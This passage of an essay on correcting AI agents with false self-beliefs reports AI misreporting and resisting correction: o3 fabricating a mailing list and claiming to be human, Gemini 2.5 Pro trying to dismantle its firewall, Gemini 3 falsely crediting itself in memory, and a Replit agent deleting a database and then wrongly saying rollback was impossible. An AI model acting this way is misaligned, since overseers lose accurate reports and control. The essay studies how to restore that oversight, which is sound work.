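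If an operator had restored the chat to just before the model first claimed to be human, the message about the secret would still have been there, and the model could easily have made the claim again. Whatever caused the claim was in place before any sign of it was visible. The writer concluded that the model had been in a "fairly robust latent state".

The message may instead have caused the belief. Once a chatbot has announced that it has a secret, being human is a fairly natural secret for it to have. In either case, a checkpoint that includes the message isn't clean. Checking whether an earlier checkpoint was clean would have required continuations generated from before the message, and the essay doesn't report any. It also doesn't report how many continuations were generated or how many contained the claim, so this is weak evidence about how often such a state persists.

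The method is useful anyway, since an operator can apply it to any checkpoint before relying on it. The operator starts several copies from the checkpoint, replaces their tools with harmless imitations, and looks for the false belief in what they write. If the belief returns in a share *p* of continuations, the chance that *n* independent copies all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 30%, five copies would all look clean about 17% of the time, and ten copies about 3% of the time. So a few clean runs are reassuring only if the belief would have returned often.

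Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, automate the choice. A language model first reads the history and picks out the range of steps, from *l* to *u*, that probably contains the cause of the failure, *f*. It then compares short descriptions of the checkpoints in that range and looks for

r* = max { i ∈ [l, u] : restoring checkpoint i removes f }

The checkpoint to restore is the latest one that doesn't contain the cause of the false belief, since going back further would throw away good work. But the model judges from summaries, and a summary might leave out the cause if it was something like an odd remark about a secret.

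Sometimes no checkpoint from before the false belief remains. Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default, so an agent that has been wrong about itself for a week may have overwritten every earlier one. Some methods also limit how far back they can go. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes GA-Rollback, which has a second model look for mistakes after each action but caps the length of any single rollback, so it suits a recent mistake better than a belief that has built up over days.

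### An invented example: the forgotten order

Imagine an agent that buys office supplies and whose software makes a checkpoint every 10 steps.

- At step 33, the agent emails a supplier to ask for a quote.
- At step 38, it writes in its notes that it rang the supplier and agreed a 20% discount. It has no phone.
- At step 45, it orders 200 boxes of paper, expecting the discount.
- At step 47, it emails the office manager that cheap paper is on its way.
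- At step 52, a check against its list of tools reveals that it couldn't have rung anyone.

The checkpoints at steps 40 and 50 both contain the imaginary phone call, so the last clean one is at step 30. Restoring it at step 52 loses 22 steps. Seven of these, steps 31 to 37, came before the mistake and were probably fine. With a checkpoint after every step, the operator could have gone back to step 37 and lost only 15. Noticing the error at step 46 would have helped almost as much, because restoring step 30 would then have lost 16.

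The rollback removed the agent's false belief that it had made a phone call, but it also removed the agent's record of ordering the paper. The order still exists. If the office manager asks about the paper, the agent will say that it hasn't ordered any. It may then see that stock is low and order another 200 boxes.

To prevent this, the operator can give the agent a list of what it did outside the restored files, starting from the checkpoint:

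| Step | What the agent did | Where things stand | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Asked the supplier for a quote | The supplier has replied with its full price | Read the reply and don't ask again |
| 45 | Ordered 200 boxes of paper | Accepted but not shipped | Keep or cancel this order; don't place a second one |
| 47 | Told the office manager that the paper was discounted | The manager has read the email | Send a correction |

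The list has to begin at step 30 rather than step 38, where the mistake was, because the agent has also forgotten the earlier, correct request for a quote. The entries should come from the action log and the supplier's records, because the agent's account would probably include the discount. The list should also include a note that the agent did these things itself, in a part of the run that the operator has since removed. Otherwise the agent might suspect an intruder, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it found messages it didn't remember sending.

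### Effects that stay after a restore

How long such a list needs to be depends on the agent's tools. According to VS Code, its checkpoints don't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) left checkpoints out of its comparison of recovery methods partly because they couldn't save the state of remote cloud and payment services.

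A restored agent doesn't know that an earlier action has worked. One study tested agents in the same position by letting an action take effect but losing the confirmation. With a simple rule to retry after an error, two small Llama models duplicated an action in 53% of trials. The figures were 66% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested restoring directly. All 10 restored runs repeated a payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The paper therefore proposes keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the agent.

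Newer models do much better if they can look up what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, told frontier models to perform each action exactly once. They made duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when they could check immediately, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress. So the list should include requests that haven't finished, and someone may have to check them again later. The agents' own reports were little help, because the agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

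A safeguard in the outside service can protect against gaps in the list. Many payment systems let the sender attach a unique key to a request and ignore a second request with the same key. When Sah and colleagues gave every service in their test this feature, duplicates disappeared. Gemini and GLM then recovered in 97% of the runs where they could do the task without the fault, up from 33% when only some services had it. The key has to stay the same when the agent repeats the request. A restored agent might easily make up a new one, so the surrounding software should generate the key from the details of the action.

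Some effects can be reversed by a second action, such as cancelling an order. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for agent workflows, pairs each restore with such compensating actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether an operator can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group, which includes sending an email.

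However, reversing everything isn't always right. If the office needs paper and the full price is acceptable, the operator might as well keep the order. Other people may also have started to rely on it. *DART* (2026) addresses this problem for agents with structured workflows by checking whether a rollback would undermine later work the system must preserve.

### How well rollback has worked in tests

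The best results come from Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*. Their system saves the conversation and the project files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it's stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a summary of the failed attempt, which the software adds to the restored conversation. The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and also removed one part of the system at a time:

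| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without any rollback | 62.2% |
| Restore conversation and files, with a summary | 87.8% |
| Restore files only, with a summary | 65.9% |
| Restore conversation and files, without a summary | 51.2% |
| Restore conversation only, with a summary | 43.9% |

In a separate test, the researchers continued 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, both with and without the rollback system. With it, 30% succeeded, and without it, 8% did.

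Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. Restoring only the conversation did worst, and it is the closest to the forgotten order because the agent's actions still have their effects but the agent has lost its direct record of them. The agents had a summary, which evidently wasn't enough, but they wrote it themselves and mainly covered lessons for the next attempt. An exact list of changes from the action log might work better. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of rolling back an agent that has done a lot in outside systems since the last clean checkpoint. It may be safer to leave its memory in place and correct the belief.

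Yu and colleagues also found that rollback and a record of the failed attempt work best together. In simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, agents completed 76.8% of tasks with both, 70.5% with only the record and 69.4% with only rollback. The record leaves out claims about the agent's current situation, since the restore may have made them false. If an agent picked up a key and the software then restored an earlier state, the record can include where the key was but not that the agent has it. However, an order placed outside the restored system still exists after the restore, so the agent needs to know about it.

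Rolling back more often didn't help in the same paper's comparison. GA-Rollback went back about three times per science task, and the paper's own method about once. Averaged over three benchmarks, GA-Rollback did worse than an agent with no recovery method for two of the three models. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 47.7%, compared with 62.9% for the agent with no recovery method. The researchers who ran the comparison were testing their own competing method, so the results may not show GA-Rollback at its best.

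Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, come closest to testing rollback on false beliefs. In 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, they put errors into a GPT-4o agent's stored memories, such as outdated information or memories belonging to a different user. The repair method started with the faulty memories already identified. It deleted them, traced what the agent had based on them, and reran only the steps that mattered for the answer.

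The agent then answered correctly in 85.3% of cases, compared with 40.7% after a full memory reset. But when the researchers asked the last question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected answers went wrong again. For out-of-date memories, this relapse rate was 78.1%. Rerunning nearly every step cut the overall rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. A correct answer straight after a rollback is therefore weak evidence that the false belief is gone.

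None of these studies gave an agent a false belief about itself and then restored the agent to an earlier state. The faulty memories concerned users and facts about the world, and the engineering tasks concerned code. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* gave agents a false belief about their own bodies, but without a rollback. The engineering agents also had an automatic checker that reported which requirement they had failed, whereas an agent that wrongly thinks it has a phone usually gets no such message.

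In Zhuang and colleagues' system, the agent decides whether to start a rollback, which would be risky if it were wrong about itself. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent made by Replit, a coding company, deleted a customer's database and then told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried it anyway and recovered the data. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, didn't notice that this had failed, and lost a user's files by trying to move them there. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. In both cases, the agent advising on the repair was wrong about what it had done or could do.

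## Telling the agent it is wrong

Often an operator doesn't need to clear or restore anything, because the agent accepts a correction. Andon Labs found that its agents usually apologise and correct themselves when someone points out a mistake, and Kozobarich reports that AI Village agents usually accept corrections from people. People rarely write up such cases in detail, and in most of the documented cases the agent resisted correction. The documented cases are therefore better evidence of how corrections fail than of how often they fail.

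Suppose an agent wrongly believes that it emailed a supplier on 3 March. There are at least four ways to correct it:

| Form of correction | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "You didn't email the supplier." |
| Standing instruction | A permanent line in its system prompt, such as "Don't report an email as sent until the email tool confirms it." |
| Checkable evidence | "The action log has no successful call to the email tool on 3 March. Please search the sent-mail folder." |
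| Inserted reasoning | A thought that a program adds to the agent's own, such as "I should check whether that email went." |

All four leave the false claim in the agent's context or notes, so the correction has to compete with it.

### Arguing with a model that claims to be human

*Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?* describes Discord conversations in which simply telling the model it was wrong failed badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 announced that it was a human pretending to be Claude, and when people in the chat told it that it was an AI, it held out for about a hundred messages. It argued that the real Claude would give more carefully structured answers, and that Claude's ethical guidelines would forbid claiming to be human. Sometimes it slipped into Claude's usual wording for refusing a request, but with "as a human" in place of "as an AI assistant".

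Sonnet 3.7 was using correct information about Claude as evidence that it wasn't Claude, so telling it more about Claude would probably have given it more material to defend that false belief.

One user then pretended to accept the false belief and claimed to know the human behind the account. The user posted AI-generated pictures of this person, but Sonnet 3.7 dismissed them as stock photos, so playing along worked no better than denying the belief.

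A second dispute began while the writer was working on the essay. Sonnet 3.7 joined a chat with Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 and complained that AI models were all starting to sound alike. People again tried to convince it that it was an AI, and it denied this over hundreds of messages.

Models on the server can read the last 500 messages by default, so after such a long dispute, much of what Sonnet 3.7 read before each reply would have been the dispute, including its own denials. Repeating the correction may therefore have strengthened the belief, as repeated prompts to continue may have done in *Vending-Bench*. This is a guess, because nobody compared a long argument with a short one.

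The dispute with o3 went further because o3 offered evidence. It claimed to be a human called Owen, and when someone asked why it had earlier written like a language model, it said it had just been going along with the discussion. It put its confidence that it was human at 99.97%, leaving the rest for possibilities such as being a brain in a vat. It said it could feel its laptop warming its palms and had a book by Ted Chiang on its nightstand. When people asked it to read from the book, it gave passages and an ISBN, but they were wrong. o3 lowered its confidence to 99.9% when asked whether it wanted to revise it.

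We can work out how little weight o3 gave to the failed tests. Its odds of being human fell from about 3,332 to 1 to 999 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(failing the tests if human) ÷ P(failing them if an AI)

An AI with no book would almost certainly fail, so the last probability is close to 1. The new odds are then right only if a human holding the book would fail about 30% of the time, which is absurd. If a human would fail once in a thousand attempts, o3's odds should have been about 3.3 to 1, which is still a 77% chance of being human. o3 had started out so confident that one good test wasn't enough to make being an AI more likely than being human.

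These percentages are text that o3 wrote, and it may not have calculated them. The essay doesn't mention any way for o3 to look up the passages and ISBN, so it also had to take other people's word that they were wrong, and the test result was another assertion it had to take on trust.

### The mailing list that never existed

In June 2025, the AI Village agents were preparing a public event to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the list and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

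All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. The agents finally gave up and accepted that there had never been a list. AI Digest (2025) also describes the list as a hallucination.

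The agents had reasons to doubt a bare assertion that they were wrong, because a file with the right name existed and they were producing partial copies of its supposed contents. It's also hard to convince an agent that a file doesn't exist when it can always search one more folder. Tracing where the list came from might have worked better. If o3 made the list up, its action log wouldn't show it collecting 93 addresses, and the other agents could have checked that.

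During the same project, a request to change the plan worked immediately. The agents had been looking for a venue, and o3 had made the search harder by inventing a budget and a phone. On day 20, staff asked the agents to drop the search and pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, which it could do without admitting that it had no budget. An operator who mainly needs the work to continue can sometimes change the plan in the same way, though the false belief may cause trouble again later.

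### A correction that was probably wrong

Kozobarich describes another occasion when Village agents spent a day searching for a document. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. She says they had hallucinated the document, so it would be natural to assume that it was the mailing list.

The accusation of gaslighting was probably about a later dispute over a different file, a spreadsheet called the Environment Matrix. The agents had searched for the mailing list for four days and eventually agreed that it had never existed. Village staff couldn't find the spreadsheet either and thought the agents were hallucinating, but they later reported that it was real and that o3 had forgotten to name it. AI Digest's *o3* quotes o3 using "Environment Matrix" as a search term during a search that took dozens of sessions. Kozobarich doesn't name the document, so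 this match is based on the similarity between the two accounts.

If it's right, the agents were correct and the people correcting them were wrong, but the agents still had poor evidence. According to Kozobarich, that evidence consisted of logs of their own search and of their debate about whether the file existed. They would have had the same logs if they had imagined the file.

One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that reads this may be less willing to accept the next correction, even if it is right. In both disputes, people told the agents that a file didn't exist, and neither account mentions evidence the agents could check. Asking for such evidence might have shortened the search for the mailing list and shown staff that they were wrong about the spreadsheet.

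### Standing instructions

Unlike a message, a standing instruction can't drop out of the context window.

The best-known example is the line telling o3 that it is not human and has no physical form. *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?* quotes it as an update to o3's system prompt, together with an order not to respond as if o3 had had experiences in the real world. The evidence for the line comes from unofficial copies of the prompt, not from OpenAI. One copy, Leaked System Prompts' *ChatGPT O3 System Prompt* (2025), is dated 5 June 2025. It identifies the model as ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI, and instructs it to say OpenAI o3 if a user asks which model it is. The general instructions, which come before the tool descriptions, don't include the line about not being human. OpenAI may have added it later or used it only in some versions of the prompt.

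The line suggests that OpenAI saw a problem, but it doesn't show that the line solved it. In the study of professional personas, an instruction to answer honestly made models disclose more often, but those models probably already had the right information. Claudius had a standing instruction that it was a digital agent, but it still told customers it would make deliveries wearing a blazer.

An operator also has to anticipate an error to correct it in the prompt. Nobody would have thought to write "You do not have a mailing list of 93 people" into the Village's prompt. A rule about evidence, such as not reporting an email as sent until the tool confirms it, covers many unanticipated errors.

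According to the essay's theory, firm denials of human-like states can lead a model to claim to be human. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 denied such states less firmly, and they spent a long chat comparing books they had supposedly bought while drunk at 3 am. According to the essay, they knew throughout that they were pretending. If this theory is right, a standing instruction should say that the agent is a language model without a body and leave out claims about what an AI can't feel or find funny. The evidence is only a handful of chats, but the shorter instruction has no drawback.

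### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile adversary

The fullest account of a correction with checkable evidence concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Village agent that had published a plea for help in 2025. By June 2026, it believed that an intelligent adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" containing what it called "irrefutable proof". The false belief was about its situation rather than what it was, but it affected nearly everything Gemini did. In the previous week, when it was supposed to be playing text adventure games, it reported hostile attacks 58 times and officially played no games, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). It was also trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto.

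On 22 June, staff asked every other agent to help. The agents could talk to Gemini in the group chat and control its computer remotely. Staff also told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real", so humouring Gemini wasn't part of the plan. The main steps were these:

1. Gemini asked for help in getting past a "network blockade" and searched the web for a program to take down its firewall. When the search worked, it concluded that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that its query had been specific enough to get through.
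2. The other agents began to argue with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it that the adversary was all in its head, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were ganging up on Gemini and proposed that everyone wait.
3. Gemini said it would prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall program abandoned in 2005. GPT-5.2 refused to change the firewall, and Opus 4.8 asked Gemini not to use the program. Gemini agreed that starting with it would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".
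4. The agents offered evidence of their own. GPT-5.4 checked the network and found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Firestarter listed were what any firewall would block.
5. Gemini ran two tests that the others had recommended. It used curl, a command that fetches a web page, and it simulated installing some software. Both worked.
6. Gemini wrote that the results disproved the blockade and that it was "formally retracting" its belief in a hostile adversary.

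The accounts don't give an exact time for every message, so steps 3 and 4 may have overlapped.

The web search and the curl test both showed that Gemini could reach the internet, but Gemini dismissed the search as a successful trick and accepted curl as proof. One possible reason is that the other agents had proposed curl as a test before anyone knew the result. Gemini also ran the test itself, whereas o3 had to rely on others to tell it that the ISBN was wrong.

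Gemini reached the right conclusion, but only one of its two tests really supported it. Gemini gave too much weight to the other, a simulated installation. Such a simulation downloads no software and can work from package lists already on the computer, so it could have succeeded without a connection.

### How long it took and what caused it

AI Village says that Gemini recovered in nine minutes, counting to when it declared that its "watch", the vigil it had been keeping against the adversary, had been handed to the group. AI Digest says recovery took about three hours, counting until Gemini had a working connection to Hyphanet and had published a site there. Hyphanet's control page was running by 17:36, but publishing took longer.

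It's less clear when the nine minutes began. Staff's request is timestamped 16:00, but AI Digest's summary puts the agents' explanation that Gemini wasn't under siege at 17:04. The nine minutes probably cover the most intense part of the exchange rather than the whole time since the request. The times may also be wrong, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary and it carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

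According to the summary, Gemini recovered because it asked for the first time whether curl worked. That may be true, but many other things changed that afternoon. Gemini had a new goal, fifteen agents were in one chat room, and several of them disapproved of its plan. They also helped it install the program it had wanted. Gemini gave up on dismantling the firewall before it ran the tests, so the other agents' arguments evidently had some effect without the tests.

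To separate these causes, we would need to run copies of Gemini from its state that morning, giving one only the arguments and another only the suggestion to run curl. Without that test, we know that the successful correction included checkable evidence, but not whether the evidence made it succeed.

It also wouldn't be safe to conclude that a large group of agents is a good way to correct one. The Village's agents were right this time, and GPT-5.4 had checked the network itself, but less than two months later many of the same agents agreed that a hacker had written Opus 4.5's messages. The group was also disorganised. Several agents typed into Gemini's computer at once and garbled its commands, until Claude Opus 4.7 told everyone but one to stop. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered its educational games about forty times, including after others had asked it to stop.

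### From an adversary to bugs

AI Village reports that Gemini's memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini also started working on the Village's goals again.

But it was no better at them than before, because it now blamed its failures on bugs. It mostly fails because it clicks in the wrong place and has strange ideas about how to solve technical problems. The new explanation is also false, though much less harmful than the old one, since an agent that blames bugs is unlikely to dismantle its firewall. But blaming bugs still prevents Gemini from learning that it misclicks.

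The tests couldn't have corrected this, because they showed that the network worked and neither involved clicking on anything. If misclicks caused many of the supposed attacks, the correction removed Gemini's explanation without stopping the misclicks. Gemini would naturally look for another explanation, and bugs were an obvious choice.

A better test of this belief would be to have another agent click the same button. If that agent has no trouble, the button probably isn't broken. During a week in which the Village agents gave each other therapy, o3 said it tended to blame outside bugs when its own approach might be at fault. According to AI Digest, it suggested that teammates ask it, "Ground-truth check—can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?" That question would also suit Gemini.

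One such test may not be enough for an agent with a long memory. Village staff have pointed out that when an agent's notes contain dozens of interface errors, a person's explanation that it misclicked is only one line among them. When the agent next shortens its notes, it may well keep the errors and drop the explanation. The operator should therefore correct the old entries as well as add a new one.

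### Adding a thought to the agent's reasoning

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Reasoning Inception, or ReIn, that puts the correction among the agent's own thoughts. A second model, the inception module, watches the conversation for errors. When it detects one, it writes a plan for recovering, and the software inserts this plan as a step in the agent's reasoning. For each user message, the procedure is as follows:

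1. The module F reads the visible conversation C, the user's latest message u, the list of tools L, and a table Φ that matches known types of error to recovery plans.
2. It returns either "No" or "Yes" with a plan, ρ.
3. If the answer is "Yes", the software turns the plan into a thinking step, r = think[ρ]. Otherwise r is empty.
4. The software adds r to everything the agent can read, C̃, which also includes its past tool calls and their results: Ĉ = C̃ ∪ {r}.
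5. The agent chooses its actions from Ĉ in the usual way until it replies to the user.

For example, a customer with two flights might write "cancel that one". The module could classify the message as ambiguous and insert a plan to file an internal error report. The agent would then read the plan as the first thought of its turn. The method doesn't change the agent's weights or its system prompt.

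To test it, the researchers adapted τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They made 588 conversation openings in which the user had asked for something that was either ambiguous or beyond what the service could do. After an ambiguous request, the agent had to file an error report and still do what the user wanted. After an unsupported request, it had to transfer the user to a person. The agents were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5.

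Without ReIn, the agents almost never succeeded with ambiguous requests and succeeded with about 20% of unsupported ones. Every inception module tested improved the results significantly. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, helped least because it often failed to detect the error. ReIn also helped with two types of error that were missing from the module's table. Results improved less when the recovery instructions were written into the system prompt, or when the agent criticised and revised its own answer.

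The near-zero starting point makes the improvement look larger than it probably is. The error report was a new requirement that the agent's original system prompt didn't explain, so an agent that just asked the customer which flight to cancel would have failed. A fairer comparison is with the version in which the system prompt gave the agent instructions for recovering.

An inserted thought doesn't always control what the agent does. In another experiment, the researchers changed the plan for ambiguous requests so that the agent had to begin its reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience", without using any tool. The success rate was 0%. They concluded that the agent gives inserted text less authority than its system prompt, and that the text works only when there is a matching tool to call.

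None of this concerned false beliefs about the agent itself, because all the errors came from users. If the results carry over, "I should search the sent-mail folder" would be a more promising thought to insert than "I am not human", because it gives the agent a way to use a tool. The module would also need access to the action log. ReIn's module reads only the visible conversation and the list of tools, so it might detect that an agent with no phone tool had promised to call someone, but not that an email had failed.

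A more serious objection is that the agent may mistake the inserted thought for its own. That may be part of why the method works, but it gives the agent a false record of its own reasoning, which is the kind of error the operator is trying to fix. The agent might later write in its notes that it realised the email hadn't been sent and decided to check, and a person reading them could conclude that the agent can catch such mistakes unaided. If the module was wrong, the agent would also have no sign that the mistake came from outside.

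The software could label the thought as written by another program, but the thought would then be much like an ordinary correction message, and Kim and colleagues don't report whether it would still work as well. At a minimum, the action log should record the thought's source. For false beliefs about the agent itself, an open message seems better until someone shows that the benefits of disguising the correction as the agent's own thought outweigh the drawbacks.

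### What to write

These cases suggest some fairly simple rules for a correction message, although nobody has tested them together.

A correction should state one specific fact. An argument about whether the agent is really an AI can continue for hundreds of messages, but it's easy to check whether a particular email is in a folder. If a shopkeeping agent has promised to deliver something in person, the person correcting it could tell it that it is a language model, point to its list of tools, and ask which one it would use to make the delivery.

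The message should refer to a record that the agent didn't write and ask for one test that the agent can run itself. It should also state in advance what the result would mean, so that the agent can less easily explain the result away, as Gemini did with its web search. Asking for several tests at once makes it easier for the agent to ignore the one that fails.

The operator shouldn't suggest how the agent came to be wrong unless the records show it. Claudius invented a story about an April Fool's joke to explain its behaviour, and an agent might adopt an operator's guess just as readily. It's better to avoid the language of the false story, which Opus 4.8 kept when it told Gemini, truthfully, that "the watch was never under siege". It's also better not to ask the agent why it made the claim, since the GPT-5 agent's imaginary shopping script became more detailed with every question.

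One person or program should send the message, and it should hold back any action that depends on the disputed claim until the agent has run the test. If the agent rejects the result, repeating the correction probably won't help. A message about the supplier could read:

> You did not email the supplier on 3 March. The action log shows one call to the email tool that day, at 14:12, and it returned an error. Please search the sent-mail folder for messages to the supplier dated 3 March and report how many you find. If there are none, the line in your notes saying you sent the email is wrong and needs to be replaced. Please don't contact the supplier until you have reported the result.

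## Handing the problem to a person

If an agent rejects a well-supported correction, or a mistake would be too costly, the operator can escalate the problem to a person. The agent, a program or an observer can start this, and each is likely to miss different problems:

| Who starts it | What prompts it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It judges that it needs help | Errors it doesn't know it is making |
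| Software | A rule, such as too many failed tool calls or a claim that contradicts the log | Anything the rules don't cover |
| An observer | A person or another agent notices something odd | Anything nobody is watching |

### When the agent asks for help

An agent can ask for help sensibly if it knows what it's missing. The Next Web reports that the day after Andon Market opened, its AI manager, Luna, lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. The email was clumsy, but it described the real problem to people who could solve it.

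An agent with a false belief about itself relies on that belief when it decides whom to contact and what to tell them. Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team when employees questioned its claim to be human, and the agent that thought it had closed its vending business reported a $2 daily fee to the FBI. Gemini 3 Pro asked for coffee to help the tired human it had imagined. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) reports that this had no effect on Gemini's performance, though Gemini thought it had helped.

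Sometimes the false belief is about the people who could help. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe AI Village agents who convinced themselves that staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. Gemini 2.5 Pro imagined a chat icon on its toolbar, and when it clicked there, the calculator opened. It then used the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

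### Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help

In summer 2025, the Village agents competed to run the most profitable merchandise shop. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported repeated technical failures, including an unresponsive "Publish" button, a folder it couldn't open and a broken terminal. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on a public website. In the message, it blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" (Carrigan, *Why we need a machine sociology #5*). It also wrote that it couldn't compete, or even ask for help "through normal channels" (Carrigan, 2025, *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*).

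Most of this was wrong. The software behind Gemini's terminal did have a real fault at one point, but most of the supposed bugs were Gemini's own misclicks and badly filled-in forms. It had opened a shop about six days before it said it couldn't compete. It had also already emailed the Village's help desk and ignored the reply.

People stepped in the next day. Humans couldn't normally use the chat during the competition, so Zak, a member of staff, arranged special access for himself and Larissa Schiavo, who had talked with Gemini before. Gemini kept leaving to check its email, and both of them had to call it back. Schiavo asked how it was feeling, and it replied that it was relieved but anxious about the time it had lost. Zak worked out that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing a tool for locating buttons on the screen. Gemini's computer was also fully restarted.

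Gemini then got back to work, uploaded its T-shirt design about a day later, and finished the competition with four sales. We can't tell which part of the help worked, because the restart, the advice about clicking and the encouragement all came at about the same time.

The false belief soon returned. In its own account of the competition, Gemini admitted that it had misclicked but blamed bugs for later delays. In December 2025, after the Village's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error, Gemini wrote in its memory that its catalogue of failures consisted of "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". About ten days later, going by the day numbers that Pillay and Kozobarich and Horwitz give, it was writing to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs" in a chess tournament.

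Staff replied that it was the last day of the tournament and Gemini could do its best with workarounds. Gemini called their behaviour "deeply disappointing", quit and made itself the tournament's historian. The reply was reasonable if staff only wanted the tournament to finish, but they did not challenge the idea that the bugs were real. When Gemini came to believe in a hostile adversary in 2026, staff started the intervention themselves. Their message, which AI Digest published, said they had "noticed you are currently struggling".

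Gemini 3 Pro made a more useful request. When the director said that Gemini models tended to mistake their own errors for bugs, it asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. The volunteer couldn't, which was good evidence that the director was right. But according to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 then falsely wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and didn't mention the director.

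### Alarms from software and observers

Software can stop an agent faster than a person can, if someone has written the right rule. Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, recommends automatic cutoffs for every outside service an agent uses. A cutoff might trip when half of all requests fail within a minute, or after five timeouts in a row. The system then tries another tool, then falls back to a reduced service, and finally hands the problem to a person. AWS warns that relying only on people to recover failed agents scales poorly.

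Handing the problem to a person after a set number of errors is sensible when a service is broken, but an agent's false beliefs about itself often produce no errors to count. If an agent clicks the wrong button, the click still works. If it claims to have sent an email without calling the email tool, there is no failed call. Checking the agent's claims against the log would catch the false claim about the email but might not reveal the wrong click.

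The order of the steps may need to change too. An agent that wrongly thinks it's under attack could use an alternative tool to act on that belief. If a check finds that such an agent is about to do something irreversible, it would be safer to involve a person before offering the agent an alternative tool.

Observers can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they may notice them late. Village staff usually wait for agents to contact them, so Gemini had spent a week reporting hostile attacks before the June intervention. At Andon Market, an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before people asked Luna to look up its own attendance policy.

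### Who has the authority to decide

An agent can also be wrong about who is in charge. In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic planned to make another agent its manager, with the title of CEO, and held a vote on the new agent's name.

An employee, Mihir, suggested the name "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. Someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the job to the agent they had intended, Seymour Cash.

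If Claudius had needed to escalate a decision at that point, it might well have sent it to Mihir. Operators should therefore keep the list of approvers somewhere the agent can't change it.

Claudius was also wrong about its own authority. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer. Another employee pointed out that Claudius wasn't authorized to hire anyone. Claudius backed down but said that the decision "would need CEO approval anyway", so it may still have thought that it could hire someone with permission from the CEO, Seymour.

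Seymour wasn't much of a safeguard. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law banned such contracts.

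Anthropic thinks Seymour, the CEO agent, shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. That is plausible, though Anthropic doesn't report trying a different model as CEO. The possibility of shared blind spots is a reason not to count approval by a second copy of the same model as independent review.

Required procedures helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. Neither requirement relied on Claudius noticing that it was wrong. But Anthropic was changing the model, tools and instructions at the same time, so we can't tell from its account how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

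### The dismissal at Andon Market

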